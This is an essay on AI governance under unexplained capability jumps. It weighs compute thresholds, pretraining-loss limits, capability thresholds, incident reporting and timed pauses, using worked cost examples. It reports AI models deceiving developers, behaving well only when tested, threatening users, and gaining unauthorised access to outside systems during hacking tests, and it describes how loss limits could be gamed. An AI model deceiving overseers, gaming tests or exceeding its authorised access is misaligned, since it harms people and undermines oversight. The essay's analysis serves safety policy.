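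Benedick, the chief US negotiator, remembers it differently. During the talks, most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly because it did not fit their models and might have had a natural cause. The case for controls rested on the general theory from 1974. The evidence for that theory was also incomplete. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss at middle latitudes, and the models' predictions changed with each refinement.

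The dates of the diplomacy support him. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay drawing on his book of the same name, describes how the United States and its allies got the 1987 target adopted in March 1985, two months before the hole became public. Bhartia and McPeters also think the hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing, though it helped people accept the phase-out that followed. Public alarm was not an obvious cause either. Dialogue Earth cites an American poll from the winter after the signing in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems. Solomon and her co-authors give the hole a little more weight, calling it a "vivid backdrop" to the talks.

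The Montreal Protocol would probably have been agreed even without the discovery of the ozone hole, so it is a narrower precedent than it first appears. Governments acted on a plausible but unconfirmed theory of harm, rather than with no idea of how the chemicals might hurt people. For an AI model, the equivalent theory would describe what someone could do with a capability. People can see why a model that breaks into computers is dangerous without knowing which of its weights make the break-ins possible.

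The negotiators' theory was too optimistic, but the treaty allowed for that possibility. Expert panels periodically reassess the science, and governments have used their findings to tighten the rules. The list of controlled chemicals has grown from 8 to more than 90.

Economics also mattered. Declassified records in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers helped sway his cabinet. Officials can make the same kind of economic comparison for a capability that nobody understands.

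### Weighing a restriction against a release

Suppose a company finds an unexplained capability in a new model. It puts the chance that the capability is dangerous at 5%. If it is dangerous, releasing the model does 400 units of harm a month. Restricting it costs 10 units a month in lost benefits. The expected harm of release is

0.05 × 400 = 20 units a month

Restriction is worthwhile even though the capability is probably harmless, because it costs half as much as the expected loss from not restricting. The company does not need an exact probability, only to know whether the chance of danger is above 10/400, or 2.5%.

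Now suppose that a three-month test would catch 80% of dangerous capabilities and never condemn a harmless one. If the test itself costs almost nothing, the price is three more months of restriction, or 30 units. Out of 1,000 capabilities like this one, 50 would be dangerous. The test would catch 40 of those and pass the other 10, along with all 950 harmless ones. Among the 960 that pass, the chance of danger is therefore

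10 / 960 ≈ 1%

and the expected harm of release is about 4 units a month. That is less than the 10 that restriction costs, so the company should release the model, even though it still has no explanation.

| Policy | Expected cost over 24 months |
|---|---|
| Release at once | 480 |
| Restrict throughout | 240 |
| Test for three months, then release if the model passes | 122 |

The last figure includes the 4% of cases in which the model fails the test and stays restricted.

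The result depends heavily on what share of dangers the test catches. If it caught only 40%, 30 of the 980 capabilities that passed would be dangerous. The expected harm after a pass would be about 12 units a month, and restriction would still be the better choice. With these numbers, a test has to catch just over half of all dangers before a pass justifies release. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the test could catch fewer than that, and the company might not know.

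### How a pause should end

A company could instead keep the restriction until someone explains the capability. Under the same assumptions, the downside of waiting would depend on which earlier case this one resembled.

| Time to an explanation | Earlier case | Cost of restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Nuclear fission | 15 |
| 4 months | Emergent misalignment, first plausible account | 40 |
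| 12 months | Grokking, in one small network | 120 |
| 4 years | Sudden abilities in small language models | 480 |
| Over 40 years | Superconductivity in copper oxides | Over 4,800 |

Waiting for the test means losing 30 units, whatever the result. The loss from waiting for an explanation has no upper limit, and nobody can tell at the start which row applies. People may also disagree about whether an explanation has been found. With emergent misalignment, a company that wanted to release its model could cite OpenAI's account, while a critic could cite the specialists who dispute it.

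Once a model has passed the test, its developer can release it, keep looking for an explanation, and withdraw it if the explanation reveals a problem. Restricting the model in the meantime would mean a loss of 10 units a month, compared with about 4 for releasing it. The calculation changes if nobody can undo the release, as when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to copy. If people would use the model for 24 months, publishing it straight after the test has an expected loss of about 100 units. Waiting for an explanation that settled whether to publish would bring the loss to about 32 units if it took three months and about 121 if it took twelve. Waiting is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about ten months, so a developer that chooses to wait should set a time limit in advance.

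A well-designed pause has a test that can end it, a date for the result, and a decision made beforehand about what each result will mean. The pause should not lapse automatically on that date, because a developer could then end it by delaying the testing. If the result is unclear, whoever imposed the pause can renew it for another fixed period, but should have to give a reason each time. An explanation can also end the pause early. Some surprises will turn out to be mistakes, and a good test should reveal those too.

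### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

This decision is an instance of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma." The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentioned "sudden leaps" in capability as a case in which waiting for stronger evidence might make it impossible to reduce the risk. It described two kinds of rules that might help. The first kind takes effect when new evidence of danger appears, and the second requires a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. In the invented example, the first kind would allow release, with an expected loss of 20 units a month until the evidence arrived.

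Some researchers and politicians want AI policy to meet a high standard of evidence. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors wrote that governments should hold risks to such a standard before adopting "highly committal" policies. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had also appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed an AI safety bill that year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) then addressed the evidence dilemma for the state.

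*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also focus on harms that are easy to measure, and a technology can work well for years before its first disaster. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. The paper quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

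Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding a use. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, allow outside risk assessments or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence and usually cost little. They list 15 such measures.

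Bommasani and other supporters of evidence-based policy also want governments to produce evidence instead of waiting for it. They favour testing before release, more disclosure, incident reporting and legal protection for outside researchers. The two sides therefore disagree less about process rules than the titles of their papers suggest. They differ mainly over how much evidence governments should have before imposing a substantive restriction.

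Casper and colleagues are right that ignorance is a reason to look for evidence, but a process rule is worth having only if the evidence could change a decision. If the test in the invented example caught 20% of dangers, the expected harm after a pass would be about 16 units a month, so the company would keep the restriction whatever the result.

The 5% is harder to agree on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, whom Casper and colleagues quote, say that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. This is a strong objection to any precise figure, but deciding to release a model also requires judging that the chance of danger is low enough. In the example, people who put the chance at 5% and at 20% can agree to restrict, and those who put it at 1% and at 2% can agree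 to release. Only people on opposite sides of 2.5% need to settle their difference, and they can use the test to do so.

The ozone treaty offers support for both sides. Governments restricted CFCs before anyone had proved that these chemicals were harming the ozone layer, which favours Casper and colleagues. But the negotiators had eleven years of published theory when the process began, and a nearly 1,100-page assessment by about 150 scientists. A laboratory that finds a new capability a few weeks before a planned release has no comparable body of research to draw on.

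Google DeepMind has tried to deal with the dilemma by preparing for some risks now and deferring others until it knows more about the capabilities involved. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe, but warns that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire. The company expects to foresee the deferred risks before they materialise, as long as safety research speeds up alongside the rest of its work. That is reasonable if capabilities improve gradually, but a jump could bring a deferred risk forward before the company had prepared for it. It would be safer to decide, when deferring each risk, which test result would end the deferral.

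## Rules for AI capabilities that no one can explain

A rule's trigger is the event that obliges someone to act, such as a test result that a developer has decided it will act on. By late 2026, laws, agreements and company policies on AI used or proposed triggers based on computing power, pretraining loss, measured capability, incidents and elapsed time. None of these triggers requires anyone to explain the capability. They differ in how much people have to foresee and in whether they take effect before or after a jump.

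### Computing power

A developer can estimate how much computing power a pretraining run needs before starting it:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

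Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

A computing threshold covers jumps that nobody predicted, because it applies to every large model, whatever the model can do. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had assumed far more. If Anthropic's figure includes every stage of training, as California's does, those models fall outside the state's definition of a frontier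 model, and the duties attached to each frontier model do not apply to them.

The gap will probably grow. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, below even the European line. Legislators could keep lowering the line, but the rules would then cover many ordinary models too. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, though officials would first have to notice what it can do.

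### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposed another trigger when he published OpenAI's loss figures. Developers would adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

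A loss limit appeals to people worried about jumps because developers can forecast loss. A company could use smaller models to predict that a planned run would cross the limit, and cancel it before the new model existed, without having to guess which abilities the model would have. Unlike a computing threshold, a loss limit also accounts for more efficient training. It would have been relevant in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times faster, according to calculations by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham.

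Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea, and Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to set limits on, according to Mowshowitz. Pachocki himself named four difficulties: companies' figures are hard to compare, a given loss does not correspond to a test result that people can act on, the measure leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily solve the first problem by preparing a shared set of text. They worry less about the second and fourth because they want to slow AI development now, whatever a particular loss implies. But someone who is undecided about slowing down still needs a reason to set the limit at 0.70 instead of 0.65, and nobody has been able to predict what models can do at either level.

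Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December. He considers loss an excellent research tool and supports sharing the figures, but objects to basing a limit on loss alone, mainly because models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a worse loss of about 0.90 and scored 149. A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a model with a low loss is probably at least fairly capable, but that a high loss doesn't show that a model is weak.

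Kaplan expects that a limit might also lead companies to pretrain smaller models and rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Lorica reports that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the time to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues share both worries. They think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better models despite the limit.

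Unused improvements could even cause a jump. Suppose companies stop at a limit for six months while their research continues at a pace that would normally lower loss by 0.156 a year, the rate since February 2026. When the limit ends, the next model's loss could fall by about 0.08 in one step, as much as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Rivals might also steal the better methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay does harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that developers could lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well.

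The remaining problem is that developers could cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z, so its loss would be infinite on any text containing one. A subtler version could give each token containing a Z a probability of one in a million. If one token in 200 contains a Z, this would raise the model's average loss by nearly 0.07. A model that should score 0.69 would then score about 0.76 and appear to meet a required minimum loss of 0.70, although it could do almost everything it could before. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to reveal its capabilities. Some cases would be hard to judge, such as when a company changes its tokenizer or trains its model to predict several tokens at once.

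Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, as long as a competent outside body judges compliance. Incomplete limits would be harmful mainly if they replaced better ones.

Kaplan's alternative, as Faisal describes it, starts with a score for the finished model, such as the Epoch index. Companies would also check whether the model can get past monitoring systems and estimate how far AI has sped up their own research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. This approach would cover the gains from reinforcement learning that a loss limit misses. But a developer can score a finished model only after training it, whereas a loss limit could stop the training run. The indices also showed no break in 2026 when loss did, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can make a model look better than it is by training for particular benchmarks. Since each measure has missed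 a change that the other showed, it would be safer to use both.

### Measured capability

The leading companies already have capability thresholds in their safety policies. A company describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests each new model for it and adds safeguards if the model comes too close to having it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both work roughly this way. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds.

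| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Block dangerous requests, vet users who need exemptions and protect the model's weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and warn policymakers about the most worrying routes |
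| Commit sabotage that could raise the odds of a global catastrophe, using its access inside important organisations | Publish an assessment of its abilities, its tendencies and the company's monitoring |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research, starting with AI research | Log all critical development work, strengthen security and publish reports for outside review |

An ability can cross one of these thresholds even if no one can explain it. If a model suddenly starts giving useful advice on nerve agents, a good test will detect the change, whatever the cause. But the first three thresholds cover only dangers that someone thought to list, and a company can miss even those if it tests badly. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times.

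Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin, so that a model that passed the tests would still be safe after a sixfold increase in scale. This margin would matter if abilities jumped. Anthropic also admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict whether a model had the margin. It thought the risk was small while abilities improved smoothly, but added that it might need such predictions later.

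The research threshold is broader. A model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles from its earlier rate, measured over at least three model generations. Anthropic has apparently already reached this doubling. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

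The doubling rule comes closest to being a rule for unexplained jumps. It measures progress in overall ability, so nobody has to predict which task will improve. It also requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so Anthropic would not have to wait for specialists to agree on what caused its own acceleration.

Even so, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed its early warning threshold. METR published that finding in November, almost four months later.

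Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic now promises some steps only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking them too. Joliot gave Szilard a similar answer in 1939, when Szilard proposed keeping fission research secret.

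GovAI describes these policies as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they set and test capability thresholds, but leaves the choice of thresholds largely to them. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, goes further on timing by requiring them to estimate when they expect to reach the next level of risk and to run lighter tests at set points during development. An estimate would not prevent a jump, but if a model reached that level two years early, the company would have a clear reason to investigate.

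In 2026 companies also acted on test results and observed abilities without waiting for explanations. When Anthropic first released Claude Mythos, which had strong hacking skills, it restricted who could use the model. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI could withhold the model because of this behaviour without knowing what caused it. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

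### Incidents and discoveries

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The EU code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

Reporting rules don't depend on forecasts, because they cover events that have already happened. They work only if someone notices the event and it fits the rule's definition. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If a model broke into a stranger's computer without injuring anyone, the event might not be covered.

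Such a case is plausible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems while taking hacking tests built by an outside partner. The partner had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

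Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed some transcripts, and the company found a fourth incident, from January, in August while collecting material for METR, about seven months after it occurred. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten this kind of delay, so a reporting rule must also require companies to search for incidents.

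OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, and politicians responded. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, discussed them at a hearing on 30 September. The day before, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

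1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor checks the controls too.
4. A committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Monitoring during training could reveal an unexpected ability before any release. But the accord is voluntary, and the provisions Mascellino describes don't set a capability level or loss at which a company must stop. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Anthony Aguirre had already objected to relying on voluntary frameworks in his response to an order Trump signed in June (Future of Life Institute, *FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026).

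The EU may soon test its stronger powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the incidents happened. If they are right, the Act would not apply to many jumps in capability when a developer first sees them, in an unreleased model.

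A discovery can also prompt action before any harm occurs. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards by mid-2027.

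As in 1940, people had already heard that something important was possible, but the details could still be kept secret. The decision to withhold them did not require explaining how the models found the weaknesses, because cryptographers could check the mathematics directly. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The secrecy may not last, since other laboratories' models could find the same weaknesses, but even a few months would give organisations time to change their software.

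### Elapsed time

Some rules require new evaluations after a fixed period, whatever earlier tests showed. Anthropic's first policy set this period at three months. The company once finished three days late because it wanted to improve the evaluations, and it later extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. A longer interval can allow better tests, but a jump in capability could also go unnoticed for longer.

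The order Trump signed in June asks companies to give the government early access to new models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that officials cut the voluntary review period to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier draft.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model can help build the next one. His plan also includes compulsory risk assessments,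 outside testing, and government power to block risky training.

These waits are short compared with the time it has taken to explain surprising AI behaviour. The table uses the earlier assumption that a capability has the same chance of being explained every month.

| Wait | Use | Still unexplained if half are explained within 4 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's own research | 92% | 97% |
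| 30 days | Voluntary US government review | 84% | 94% |
| 60 days | Amodei's shorter proposal | 71% | 89% |
| 90 days | Amodei's longer proposal | 60% | 84% |

On these figures, most capabilities would still be unexplained after 90 days. That time is better spent on tests that could change the decision, such as a test of whether a model can evade monitoring.

A developer that delays using a new model for research, not just releasing it, has a chance to discover an unexpected talent for AI research before the model begins to speed up the company's work. But Amodei's legal version of this delay would apply only to a "much stronger" model, so regulators would still need a way to measure strength. A model that looked like a small improvement on the usual tests could fall outside the rule and still have a dangerous new skill.

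The delay in training may achieve little by itself. The AI Futures Project modelled a six-week delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay, and other companies have not agreed to stop. The delay's value would then depend mostly on what Anthropic does with the six weeks, or on whether others follow.

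### When safety depends on weak models

A company can meet all its current duties and still be unprepared for a jump in capability. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capability, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

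Invented numbers show why the reason for a low risk matters. Suppose that

risk = chance the model could cause a catastrophe × chance it would try × chance safeguards fail

Two companies each put the chance that their model would try at 10%.

| Reason the risk is low | Could do it | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Could do it after a jump | Risk after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1% | 30% | 0.03% | 60% | 1.8% |
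| Strong safeguards | 60% | 0.5% | 0.03% | 100% | 0.05% |

Both companies could truthfully report the same risk today. A jump would multiply the first company's risk by 60, even if its safeguards stayed the same. The second company already assumes that its model is dangerous, so a jump would make much less difference. In practice, it would still have to check that its safeguards worked against a more capable model.

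Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale." It also relies partly on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. If a jump made that claim false, the company would immediately need its other protections, and it might have only the time between finishing a model and deploying it to respond.

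Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their text, though it did neither. Their judgement suggests adding a requirement to capability thresholds. If a company's safety case relies on its model being unable to do something, the company should have to show what would protect people if the next model could do it.

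### Incumbents, gaming and delay

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that new competitors, unlike large companies, can't pay for auditors and security teams or survive months of waiting. The usual reply is to exempt small developers. SB 53 applies its strictest requirements only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Anthropic also recommends in its policy that smaller companies be spared unnecessary work. But as training becomes more efficient, a small company could build a dangerous model, so an exemption based on size alone will become harder to defend. It would be better to test a small company's model cheaply first and add expensive requirements only if the results justify them.

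The charge of protecting incumbents fits some rules better than others. A limit on loss that applied to every company would hold back the leading company first and let its rivals catch up. A rule that only approved auditors may examine models could favour incumbents if they helped choose the auditors.

Companies can game every trigger except perhaps the calendar. They can train just below a computing threshold, make a model's loss look worse, skip benchmarks on which their models do well or define incidents narrowly. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Using several measures makes cheating harder, because a company that disguises a model's loss would still have to hide the model's ability in hacking tests and from auditors who can read the training records. Those auditors need the right to publish bad news without the company's approval.

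The hardest objection to answer is that the rules come too late. Legislators need years, a jump can appear within one training run, and an incident report comes after the event. Laws can partly avoid this by letting a regulator act on new evidence without another vote, as the EU has done. Developers can act even sooner by testing saved copies of a model during training and stopping training when a result far exceeds the forecast. That would not catch an ability nobody tests for, but the company would still have time to look further before its staff began using the model.
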